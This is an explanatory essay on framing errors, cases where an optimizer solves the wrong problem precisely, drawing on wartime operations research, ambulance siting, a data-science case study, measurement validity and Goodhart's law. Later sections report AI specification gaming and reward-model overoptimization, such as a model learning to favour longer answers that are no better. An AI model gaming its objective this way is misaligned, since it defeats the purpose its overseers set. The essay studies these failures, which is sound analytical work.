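# Errors of Problem Framing When AI Systems Optimize Public and Organizational Systems

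## What does it mean to solve the wrong problem precisely?

A framing error is the choice of a formal problem whose solution, even a perfect one, would not serve the purpose behind it. Statisticians, operations researchers and systems theorists have written about it since the middle of the twentieth century, under the older name "error of the third kind", or type III error. It can arise wherever an organization uses a procedure that searches for the best answer to decide, for example, which patients get extra care, which benefit claims to investigate, or how many nurses work a night shift. Software, including AI, now makes or shapes many such decisions. It can do everything its designers specified and still leave the organization or the public worse off because they specified the wrong problem.

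### The parts of an optimization problem

Optimizing means picking, from the available choices, the one that makes some quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that any acceptable solution must meet, and the optimum is the choice that scores best on the objective while meeting every constraint. In symbols, the problem is to find the x that maximizes f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b, where x is the choice, f is the objective and g(x) ≤ b is the constraint.

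In *Methods of Operations Research*, a textbook that grew out of the US Navy's wartime analysis group, Morse and Kimball (1951) describe a field mess station where soldiers queued to clean their mess kits at four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so say a rinse takes one minute and a wash takes three. With w wash tubs, the washing side can handle w/3 soldiers a minute and the rinsing side 4 − w. The slower side limits the overall rate, so the objective to maximize is the smaller of those two numbers. Two wash tubs give two-thirds of a soldier a minute. Three give one soldier a minute, which is 50 per cent more and the best possible with four tubs. After the unit made the change, no line formed on most days.

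Flow through the line was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The people at the station wanted clean kits and shorter waits. Flow was a good enough proxy because the soldiers kept washing as thoroughly as before. If the analyst had also been free to shorten the wash, the highest flow would have come from washing too briefly to clean the plates, and checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake.

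### The error of the third kind

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect or no difference, and can go wrong in two ways. A type I error rejects a true null hypothesis (a false alarm), and a type II error fails to reject a false one (a miss). Adams and Hester (2013), in *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, use a medical analogy: a type I error reports a disease the patient does not have, and a type II error overlooks one the patient does have. Neither category covers the mistake of choosing the wrong disease to test for.

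The statistician Frederick Mosteller described a third type of error in 1948, though it was narrower than the term "type III error" now suggests. An analyst comparing several samples to find the population with the highest values can correctly reject the hypothesis that the populations are all alike, but then pick the wrong one as the highest. For example, if one of three hospitals has longer waits, the analyst might correctly detect a difference but blame the wrong hospital. Adams and Hester quote Mosteller's passage as a source for their own definition of the type III error, "solving the wrong problem precisely", but Mosteller was describing a different mistake, in which the analyst asks the right question and gets a wrong answer.

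The broader sense comes from A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (not George Kimball, the textbook's co-author). In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) defined the error as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem" and illustrated it with cases from consulting practice. In one, an engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. The engineer said the method could not detect anything smaller and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of the whole distribution. The busy statistician handed over a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which correctly answered the question. But the 19 sizes were fixed diameters at which the engineer, after letting the material settle in a liquid, had recorded the percentage of particles that were larger. The data were those percentages,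 not a sample of particle sizes, so the problem called for a different method. The two discovered this only because one of the engineer's results fell far outside a table in the reprint.

Kimball blamed poor communication when a consultant gave the right answer to the wrong question. The client states the question too narrowly, or the consultant does not ask enough about the work behind it. Kimball also saw that nobody could count these errors, because they become known only when somebody corrects them. Checking the calculation does not reveal them, whereas later evidence tends to expose a wrong answer to the right question.

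Every model simplifies, and a simplified model can still address the right problem. *Deluded data science*, an article in the magazine *Significance*, repeats a distinction attributed to the statistician George Box between a big approximation and a small one. The big approximation replaces the problem one cares about with a formal problem, and the small one is made in solving that formal problem. Framing errors occur in the first step, and more precision in the second does not fix them. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* suggests one reason capable people make these errors. It argues that statisticians often pursue "mathematically tractable alternatives" to the question the researcher needs answered, even where standard methods could have handled the real one.

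In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, the systems theorists Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) defined the error as the probability that an analyst has solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. Their method is to describe the same situation in several basic ways, see how the value of the outcome changes between descriptions, and treat the choice among descriptions as a constrained maximization problem. Defining the error as a probability allows it to be combined with the familiar errors in one equation. Adams and Hester do this by treating formulation, analysis and action as successive steps, so that their chances of success multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a 60 per cent chance of posing the right problem, a 95 per cent chance of analysing it soundly and a 90 per cent chance of acting properly on the result. Its overall chance of success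 is about 51 per cent. Flawless analysis would raise that only to 54 per cent, while increasing the chance of posing the right problem to 80 per cent would raise it to 68 per cent.

The first figure is the weak point. Adams and Hester concede that it may be hard to estimate. More seriously, a probability defined over a set of candidate descriptions does not account for any description left out of the set. The formula is better as an argument about where to spend effort than as something to calculate.

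Some statisticians use the same name for correctly concluding that two things differ but getting wrong which one is larger, which is closer to Mosteller's sense. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, measured this error in simulated comparisons of search systems and found rates as high as 2 per cent for some measures and for small sets of test queries. They could measure it because their simulation gave them the true answer. There is no known answer to compare against for Kimball's error, which is the one that concerns the design of public and organizational systems.

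### Guns on merchant ships

A case from the Second World War shows how much a decision can depend on the choice of measure. Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Anti-aircraft guns were the obvious answer, and some ships received them, but the guns were expensive and needed in many other places. According to Morse and Kimball, people argued for nearly a year over whether to keep installing them before anyone analysed the record. The first result looked damning because gunners had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks.

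The analysts then reconsidered the guns' purpose, which was to protect the ship. A gun that spoils a pilot's aim does that even if it doesn't shoot down the plane. So they compared ships that had fired back with ships that had no gun or had not used it. *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reports that a ship under level bombing had a 25 per cent chance of being sunk if it did not fire and a 10 per cent chance if it did. Over a hundred attacks, that difference amounts to fifteen ships saved, whereas the first measure counted four planes shot down. The risk fell by a factor of 2.5, and Morse and Kimball judged that any factor above two more than justified the cost of the guns.

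Some of the gap between 25 and 10 may be due to surprise rather than to the guns, because a crew caught by surprise would often have had no time to fire, and surprise probably made a hit on the ship more likely whether or not the crew fired. The guns may therefore have helped less than the comparison suggests, but planes shot down per gun was still the wrong measure. A planner who set out to maximize it would have moved the merchant ships' guns elsewhere, and better records of planes shot down would only have strengthened the case for moving them.

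Asking the better question can also show that equipment is not worth its cost. Engineers calculated that anti-torpedo nets, hung from booms along a ship's sides, would give about 44 per cent protection against the German torpedoes then in use, which seemed a strong argument for fitting them to every merchant ship. By the time analysts reviewed the programme, 590 ships had nets, but U-boats had torpedoed only ten ships while their nets were out. The nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships with their cargoes, and the initial fitting alone had cost about twice what those were worth. The 44 per cent calculation was sound, but its system boundary, the line between what a formulation counts and what it leaves out, was too narrow because it excluded money, fuel and lost speed.

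Morse and Kimball mention the gun case under the heading "The Problem of Finding the Problem". They thought choosing the measure was often the all-important decision in an analysis.

### A test for framing errors

A failure comes from a framing error, rather than some other fault, if it would have happened even with good data, smooth delivery, and a system that met its stated objective perfectly, in the way its designers meant.

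The guns fit this description because a policy that shot down as many planes as possible could still have left merchant ships to sink. By contrast, if a hospital runs short of nurses because its software underestimated Tuesday's admissions, the failure is one of prediction, since an accurate forecast would have prevented the shortage. If the forecast was right but the roster never reached the ward, the failure is one of implementation. Real failures often mix these causes, and the test then separates the harm that perfect execution would have prevented from the harm that would have remained.

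According to Naval Gazing, RAF Coastal Command set the depth charges its aircraft dropped on U-boats to explode at 100 feet, because the average U-boat dived at two feet a second and had been out of sight for about 50 seconds when attacked. The kill rate was 1 per cent. A boat that had been under for that long had also turned away, so the charges missed it whatever their depth. In 40 per cent of attacks, the boat was still at or near the surface, and the charges exploded too far below it. Crews switched to a setting of 25 feet and stopped attacking boats that had been out of sight for more than 30 seconds. Naval Gazing reports a sevenfold improvement, while Morse and Kimball attribute a twofold improvement to the new setting.

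Whether this was a framing error depends on the objective. If the objective was to sink U-boats, the analysis was poor but the framing was sound, because fully achieving that objective would have solved the problem. If the objective was to make the charge burst at the target's average depth, the framing was wrong, because crews could do exactly that and still miss. The test therefore has to start from the objective someone actually set, not the one they would have given if pressed. It also assumes a purpose against which to judge that objective, and where people disagree about the purpose, there may be no single right formulation.

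### The purpose put into the machine

Three years after Kimball's paper, the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied a similar concern to machines that act on their own. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people who start a machine that acts too fast to be interrupted must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Much as Kimball had, he traced disappointing results to incomplete communication between two parties about their common purpose. One of his examples was a machine that learns when to launch weapons in a future war. It would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the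 country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Two of Wiener's other illustrations are similar but show different errors. In the first, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles. This is a framing error, because the factory did what the owner intended and the intention was mistaken. The second is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as consolation money after machinery kills his son. The father got the sum he named, but by a route he would never have accepted. AI researchers call the machine equivalent specification gaming, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend.

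The test's phrase "in the way its designers meant" distinguishes gaming from framing errors. The father would have had no complaint if the £200 had come by ordinary means. The bottle factory's target is itself wrong, so meeting it in a different way would not help. Designers can fix gaming by closing off the unwanted route, but a framing error calls for a new objective. Gaming is also easier to spot, at least when someone looks at how the system got its score, because the behaviour is plainly not what anyone intended. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target, can apply in either case.

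AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, starts from much the same worry. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that parts of the 1960 article overlap strongly with the site's later discussions of AI risk. Wiener wrote that an operator needs both the ability to stop a machine and the information that it is time to stop. An owner who watches only the bottle count lacks that information, and will see record output every month until the money runs out.

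## How does a public goal become something a machine can optimize?

A city may want its ambulance service to save as many lives as possible, but software cannot optimize that goal until someone decides which parts of the emergency system to include, what the software may change, what it should maximize and which records it should use. This work is called problem formulation. Managers, analysts and data scientists do most of it, although AI models now do some. Every choice leaves something out, and a serious enough omission produces a framing error.

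### The boundary and the list of actions

Some system boundary is unavoidable because no organization can weigh all its decisions against each other at once. It divides them among departments, and each picks the best option by its own measure. Economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, called this sub-optimization. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, warned that calculating with the wrong criterion means answering the wrong question. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, explained how a department can become more efficient by its own measure while the firm makes less money.

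McKean imagined a machinery firm whose delivery department wants the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours. The department sees its own costs directly and is likely to overlook costs to the rest of the firm. Suppose one method saves the department $40,000 a year but adds $60,000 to transport costs elsewhere in the firm. The department would report a saving, but the firm would be $20,000 a year worse off. The department may also overlook benefits to the rest of the firm, such as advertising space on the sides of the firm's own trucks. McKean thought this problem was worse in government offices than in firms because offices usually have no equivalent of profit to check against. An office might judge itself by licences granted per dollar or letters written per typist.

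One remedy is to make each unit pay for what it uses, but this helps only where saving money also serves the larger purpose. The US Navy was already selling clothing and printing to military units instead of providing them free. McKean expected soldiers who bought their clothes from an allowance to look after them, much as the Defense Department would want. But if they also had to buy their rifles and grenades from that allowance, they might make choices that served the department poorly.

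The list of available actions can be too narrow even when the boundary is wide enough. A program that only chooses where to station ambulances cannot recommend training security guards to treat cardiac arrest. Yet when a patient's heart has stopped pumping blood, the best hope may be a trained person in the same building. *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival* (Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan, 2007) describes a study of casinos whose security officers had learned to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and use a defibrillator, which gives the heart an electric shock. Of the patients who received a shock within three minutes of collapsing, 74 per cent survived, compared with 49 per cent of those shocked later.

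*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about software that ranks people for scarce public services. An agency might come closer to its goal by adding places than by choosing more carefully who gets the existing ones, but a ranking program takes the number of places as given.

Analysts sometimes widen the list of options. A 2017 history of decision criteria by CSBA, a US defence think tank, recounts how the Air Force asked RAND in the early 1950s to find the best overseas sites for its bomber bases, given factors such as terrain and climate. Albert Wohlstetter, the consultant on the study, realized that the bases would become increasingly vulnerable to Soviet attack, so he asked how the Air Force should base and operate the whole bomber force. Two of the four arrangements his team compared kept the bombers at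 US bases even in wartime and refuelled them on the way to their targets. According to a RAND colleague, the study made the force more secure and saved a billion dollars in planned construction. Even an excellent answer to the original question could have left the bombers at bases that an enemy could destroy.

### The objective

Ambulance planners commonly use an objective called coverage, the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within a time limit. Erkut and colleagues suggest that the most common standard is to reach 90 per cent of urgent calls within eight minutes. Coverage is easy to compute and to explain to the public, but it is a proxy for survival.

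To see how far the two can diverge, consider two invented plans for the same city. Suppose a patient's chance of survival is 0.5 × exp(−0.15t), where t is the response time in minutes. The chance starts at 50 per cent and falls by about 14 per cent of its current value each minute.

| Plan | Response times | Reached within 8 minutes | Average response | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% of calls in 7.9 minutes, 20% in 20 minutes | 80% | 10.3 minutes | 13% |
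| Q | 70% of calls in 4 minutes, 30% in 9 minutes | 70% | 5.5 minutes | 23% |

Under plan P, 80 per cent of patients have a 15.3 per cent chance of survival and the other 20 per cent have a 2.5 per cent chance, so about 12.7 per cent survive overall. Under plan Q, 70 per cent have a 27.4 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent have a 13.0 per cent chance, so about 23.1 per cent survive. A planner with an eight-minute target would choose P, and about 104 more patients per thousand would die than under Q.

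A service could meet the target in full and still save fewer patients than plan Q, which misses the target on three calls in ten. If the service reached every patient in exactly 7.9 minutes, it would have a perfect score, but only 15.3 per cent of its patients would survive. A 4-minute response counts the same as a 7.9-minute one, although the patient's chance of survival is 12 percentage points higher at 4 minutes. A 9-minute response counts as a failure, although the chance of survival is only about two points lower than at 7.9 minutes.

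Erkut and colleagues used data from Edmonton, Canada, to measure how the choice of objective for placing ambulance stations affects expected survival. They divided the city's calls among 180 locations, considered 16 possible station sites, and had a solver choose the best sites under three objectives: the most calls covered, the shortest average distance, and the most expected survivors. They repeated this for every number of stations from 1 to 16 and compared all the plans by expected survivors. The coverage plans produced up to 7.7 per cent fewer expected survivors than the survival plans, and the average-distance plans up to 23.5 per cent fewer.

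Under the coverage objective, adding a ninth station reduced the expected number of survivors. That can happen when the solver rearranges stations to bring outlying areas just inside the time limit, where few patients survive anyway. Thirteen stations were enough to cover the whole city, so a fourteenth had no value under the coverage model, while under the survival model further stations still increased the expected number of survivors. Minimizing average response time selects the better plan in the invented example, but it did worse than coverage in Edmonton. The average gives equal weight to a minute saved on a 20-minute response and a minute saved on a 4-minute one, whereas on the curve above the minute saved on the shorter response is worth eleven times as much.

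Much of coverage's disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the models more realistic. Once they allowed travel times to vary, each location had a probability of coverage that fell gradually with distance, much as survival does, instead of being simply covered or uncovered. The shortfall was then at most 5.3 per cent, and in half the comparisons there was none. When the models also allowed for ambulances being busy, coverage and survival performed about equally well. The more accurate models made up for a crude objective, but only because they gave coverage roughly the same shape as survival. Even with both refinements, the survival objective yielded on average 6.5 per cent more expected survivors than minimizing average response time, though the researchers could not rule out that their method had failed to find the true minimum response time.

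These figures are more useful for comparing plans than for predicting deaths, because the researchers assumed that response time affects survival in every urgent call the same way it does in cardiac arrest. In nearby Calgary, chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems made up only 17 per cent of top-priority calls.

### Constraints and the time horizon

Without constraints, a plan that maximizes survivors will tend to put ambulances where people live close together and leave remote districts with longer waits. Under common North American standards, ambulances should reach 90 per cent of calls within 9 minutes in urban areas, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. Adding such limits as constraints would guarantee remote districts some service. Someone still has to decide, outside the optimization, how many lives the city would give up for that guarantee.

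Ratios are especially likely to need a constraint. CSBA's history repeats an example McKean gave in 1964 of two bombing systems, one that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another that destroys 200 targets for $50 billion. The small system destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the large one only 4, so a planner who maximizes the ratio buys the small system, which may destroy too few targets to win the war. Requiring a minimum number of targets prevents this, but choosing that minimum then becomes much of the decision.

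A long list of constraints can also be a sign that the objective is wrong. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, considered a proposal to judge the warships escorting a convoy by their probability of keeping enemy submarines from getting through. Keeping every ship in harbour would probably score best. If a constraint forbids that, the next best plan is to pack the escorts very densely around a few convoys, and too little cargo may then cross the Atlantic. Another constraint could rule that out, but two plans that defeat the purpose of having escorts would already have scored best under the objective. Hitch advised analysts to beware of criteria that need repeated hedging like this. He thought they could usefully solve small problems without tackling the whole war at once, if they chose a measure consistent with the larger aim, in this case getting supplies across.

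The time horizon is the period over which results count. McKean pointed out that even "maximize profit" is incomplete without one, because one policy may earn more this year and another more next year. In 1950, a RAND study recommended that the Air Force buy large numbers of cheap turboprop bombers instead of jets. It assumed a single all-out atomic strike, so a bomber that came back had no further value in the calculation. Air Force staff objected that jets would probably do better if the surviving aircraft flew a second or third mission. The Air Force rejected the advice and bought jets, including the B-52, which was still in service more than sixty years later. Similarly, if a welfare agency judges job programmes by employment after three months, training that takes six months will look worthless, however much it raises earnings later.

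### The population and the data

The remaining choices concern which people the formulation covers and what information about them it includes. Ambulance records usually begin with a phone call, but a patient's chances of survival start to fall at collapse. For one of their calculations, Erkut and colleagues assumed that somebody sees or hears 61 per cent of cardiac arrests and calls for help after 1.2 minutes on average, roughly in line with data from King County, Washington. For the rest, they assumed an average delay of 30 minutes, which they admitted was a rough estimate. A formulation that measures time from the call leaves out that half hour and any way of shortening it. People who die without anyone calling do not appear in the records.

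De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, draw on fifteen years of applied work in government to argue that deciding which people enter the data, which sources supply it and which period it covers is as much a part of designing a model as choosing the learning algorithm. Changing any of these decisions can change how accurate and fair the result is. They also recommend comparing a system with what the organization does now, whether that is a manual rule, an informal habit or nothing. To make the comparison, the organization has to write down its current practice, and many resist because what they write down is often embarrassing.

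### How one team chose its target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, found that problem formulation continued throughout the project they studied, whereas guides to data science tend to place it before the technical work begins. One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, taking notes and interviewing colleagues. They use pseudonyms for the company and everyone in the account.

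The project belonged to a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold those details to car dealers as "leads". Brian, a project manager, wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and the business team narrowed this to whether the dealer could arrange finance for the person. Because dealers had different approval rules, the business and data science teams settled on the problem of matching each lead to the dealer most likely to arrange finance for that person.

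To learn which dealers financed which people, a model needs records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it what happened next, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said matching was impossible without those records and urged the business team to invest in collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

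The business side turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. US law prevented CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that did not make loans. CarCorp did have approximate score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, from partner firms and lending agencies, and the business team asked whether machine learning could predict the ranges for the rest. But the sources had divided the scale differently, so one might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist, Alex, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested simplifying the task to predicting whether each person's score was above or below 500. According to market analysis and industry wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval.

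That simplified the task but did not make it work. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the threshold, and Alex's models did little better than chance there. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but Alex could not tell whether it would help without having it, and they decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

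By then the goal of keeping dealers as customers had become lead quality, then a dealer's willingness to lend, then a credit score, and finally one side of a line at 500. Each step had a sensible reason at the time, usually that the data existed or that the alternative cost too much, but the steps changed how the system would treat people. Under the matching formulation, a person with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had financed similar customers, whereas under the threshold that person's details might never reach any dealer. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was simply better, because it would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the threshold might have led dealers to consider people they had previously ignored. They report that nobody on the project explicitly discussed these consequences.

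This is one unfinished project at one company. The researchers chose it because the work of formulating the problem was unusually visible, though they saw similar dynamics in several other projects. The case shows how reasonable people can drift away from a goal, but not how often that drift causes harm. The team never managed to build a perfect classifier, so no one found out whether one would have kept dealers loyal.

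### Testing whether a measure means what it should

Nobody can observe lead quality directly. Social scientists call such an abstraction a construct, and they have ways of checking whether a measure captures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends applying these checks to software that makes or informs decisions about people. Computer scientists usually test a model by how well it predicts cases it has not seen. If the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the construct, the test cases contain the same fault, and a model can predict the wrong thing with high accuracy.

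Their first check is reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar results when the construct has not changed. One well-regarded New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness based on pupils' test results, and 96 the following year. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. The UK's Universal Credit benefit had a similar fault. Its software added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods set by the date of the claim. If a worker earning £1,000 a month was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall in one period, and the software would treat the worker as earning £2,000 a month and reduce the benefit. Testing whether the result changed with the start date could have exposed the problem before claimants lost money.

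Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of it and stress that validity is a matter of degree, supported by argument. Four aspects concern meaning. The measure should look plausible, include everything that belongs to the construct, agree with other trusted measures of the same thing, and not pick up something else. The other three concern use. The measure should predict the outcomes it ought to, support what people already know about the construct, and have acceptable consequences.

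Eight-minute coverage passes some of these checks and fails others. It looks plausible because faster help saves lives, but it discards nearly all information about response times. Comparing it with survival records would reveal this weakness. CarCorp could have run a similar check by measuring how often a score above 500 matched an approval among the few dealers who shared their decisions. Hospitals that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for need could have checked patients' health, and would have found that Black and white patients with equal costs were not equally healthy.

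Agreement between measures is reassuring only if they do not share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools based on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. The checks also do not test whether the construct is the right one to measure. A measure of patients' risk of dying can be very accurate and still be the wrong basis for choosing whom to treat, if the treatment cannot help the patients at highest risk.

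### How common are badly chosen problems?

In 1956, Hitch agreed with the mathematician Bernard Koopman that the most common fallacies in operations research came from the choice of criteria. He complained that analysts used the first criterion they thought of, let the client pick one, or ran the calculation under every criterion they could think of and followed the majority. This was an experienced practitioner's judgement, and he gave no count of such errors.

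Interviews with people who build AI systems support this. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024), James Ryseff and colleagues at RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, all with at least five years' experience. The researchers listed five leading causes of failure, the first being misunderstanding or miscommunicating the problem that AI was meant to solve. This category is broader than framing errors because it includes projects that failed from confusion before producing a working system.

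Interviews like these show that practitioners recognize the problem and consider it important, but not what share of projects suffer from it. The interviewees' projects were not a random sample, the interviewees decided for themselves what counted as a failure, and engineers may find it easier to blame a manager's instructions than their own models. People on the same project can also disagree about what went wrong. At CarCorp, Alex blamed the data, while Ron, a business analyst, blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another and thought the business team had perhaps expected "magic". Neither blamed the decision to replace lead quality with a credit score.

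Asking about failed projects can also miss these errors because, as Kimball noted, they stay hidden until somebody corrects them. An ambulance service that adopted plan P to meet a target of 80 per cent of responses within eight minutes would hit the target exactly, so its engineers would have no failure to report to an interviewer.

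## When does better optimization make a badly framed goal worse?

Optimizing a badly framed goal often helps at first. A city whose ambulances are slow everywhere will probably save lives by pursuing an eight-minute response target, even though the target is a poor proxy for survival. Harm tends to come later, once the easy improvements have run out and the only way to score higher is to give up something the objective leaves out.

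### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. People in the model value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so some combinations are impossible, and each attribute has a minimum value. A designer gives an optimizer a fixed objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the optimizer improves that objective as far as resources allow.

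Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the goal is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose a transit agency has nine units of budget to divide among speed, safety and comfort. The true value to passengers is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts spent, so each extra unit spent on an attribute adds less than the one before. The agency's objective is the same sum without the comfort term.

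| Speed, safety, comfort | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Moving from the first row to the second trades comfort, which passengers have plenty of, for things they lack, so both columns rise. The even split in the second row is the best the agency can do for its passengers. Continuing to the optimum in the last row raises the objective by another 22 per cent but cuts the true value to 4.24, lower than before the agency optimized anything. Most of that loss comes in the step from the third row to the fourth, which adds 6 per cent to the objective and lowers the true value by 0.76, more than the agency gained by moving from the first row to the second.

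Leaving out comfort was sensible at the start, when a little more speed or safety was worth about 2.6 times as much as the same amount of comfort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the objective consists of the attributes that matter most at the margin, and the optimizer does not waste resources, then improving the objective also improves true value near the starting point. The guarantee does not extend to the optimum, so an objective that is a good guide for small changes can still be a framing error when an optimizer maximizes it.

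The damage in the example is limited because comfort cannot fall below zero, and losing all of it does passengers only limited harm. The second theorem covers cases with no such limit. For any level of value u, however low, fully optimizing any incomplete objective ends with a true value no higher than u if two conditions hold. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

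The proof starts with all the possible states whose true value is at least u. The first condition makes this set closed and bounded, so one state in it scores highest on the objective. From that state, the optimizer can take a little from an omitted attribute and give it to one the objective includes. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u, and so must any state that scores even higher. If the value of each attribute in the transit example followed its logarithm instead of its square root, true value would fall without limit as comfort approached zero.

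The model also applies to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure, the objective leaves it out and includes revenue, which is easy to measure. In the paper's simulation, true value rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four attributes the objective includes.

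The theorem applies only to objectives that ignore an attribute completely. Neth (2026), reviewing the result, objected that a designer might instead count every attribute, but too simply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up that objection and gives conditions under which some of these objectives also lead to the worst possible outcome. A small error can be enough, as in the paper's example of a railway junction where software sets two switches for two trains. People value the four combinations at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and collide. If the software's objective matches the first three values but scores the collision at 1.0, the software will choose the collision. Ten switches would have 1,024 combinations, and a single wrong score could still be enough. Such a failure is possible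 but not necessarily likely, because most single errors would not make a disaster look like the best option.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. They often occur together, and only some are framing errors.

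Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between measure and goal. The highest-scoring options tend to score well partly because of whatever separates the two. Suppose a city ranks its schools by test results, and half the variation in results between schools is due to chance. A school that scores 20 points above average is then typically only about 10 points better than average. The schools the city picks will still be better than most, and the fault is in the measurement, since more years of data would shrink the gap. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a different example, choosing basketball players by height alone. The framing is partly to blame there, because the selectors have left out skill, and measuring height more precisely would not help.

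In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so that a rule linking measured wind speed to damage fails in the worst storms. The transit example is another case. An agency that had only tried budgets between the first and second rows of the table would have seen its objective and its passengers' welfare rise together every time. This variant usually involves a framing error, because the optimum lies where the measure misleads, so a system does harm by reaching it as intended. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

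Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. A job centre might notice that people who attend more interviews find work sooner, and try to maximize interviews. If motivation explains both, sending everyone to more interviews will not get more people into work, and the centre has made a framing error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake in AI training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour length. Selecting high-scoring answers then produces longer answers that are no better.

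Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The bounty would have worked if people had hunted snakes as the authorities intended, so breeding them was specification gaming.

### Harmful, weak and harmless cases

The harm from over-optimization depends heavily on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They represent stronger optimization as selecting a smaller top fraction of the options ranked by M, and find that the effect on G among the selected options depends on how often ξ takes extreme values.

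Suppose an agency scores 10,000 grant applications by their estimated benefit, and misplaced decimal points have inflated ten of the scores, at random, by a factor of ten. The errors hardly matter if the agency funds the top 1,000 applications, but if it funds only the top ten, it may fund only those with inflated scores, which will be no better on average than a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for cases where the goal has a limited range and the discrepancy between the measure and the goal follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises and then falls back to the level of random choice. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the expected value of the goal keeps rising. The measure is an excellent guide if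 extreme values are sufficiently more common in the goal than in the discrepancy.

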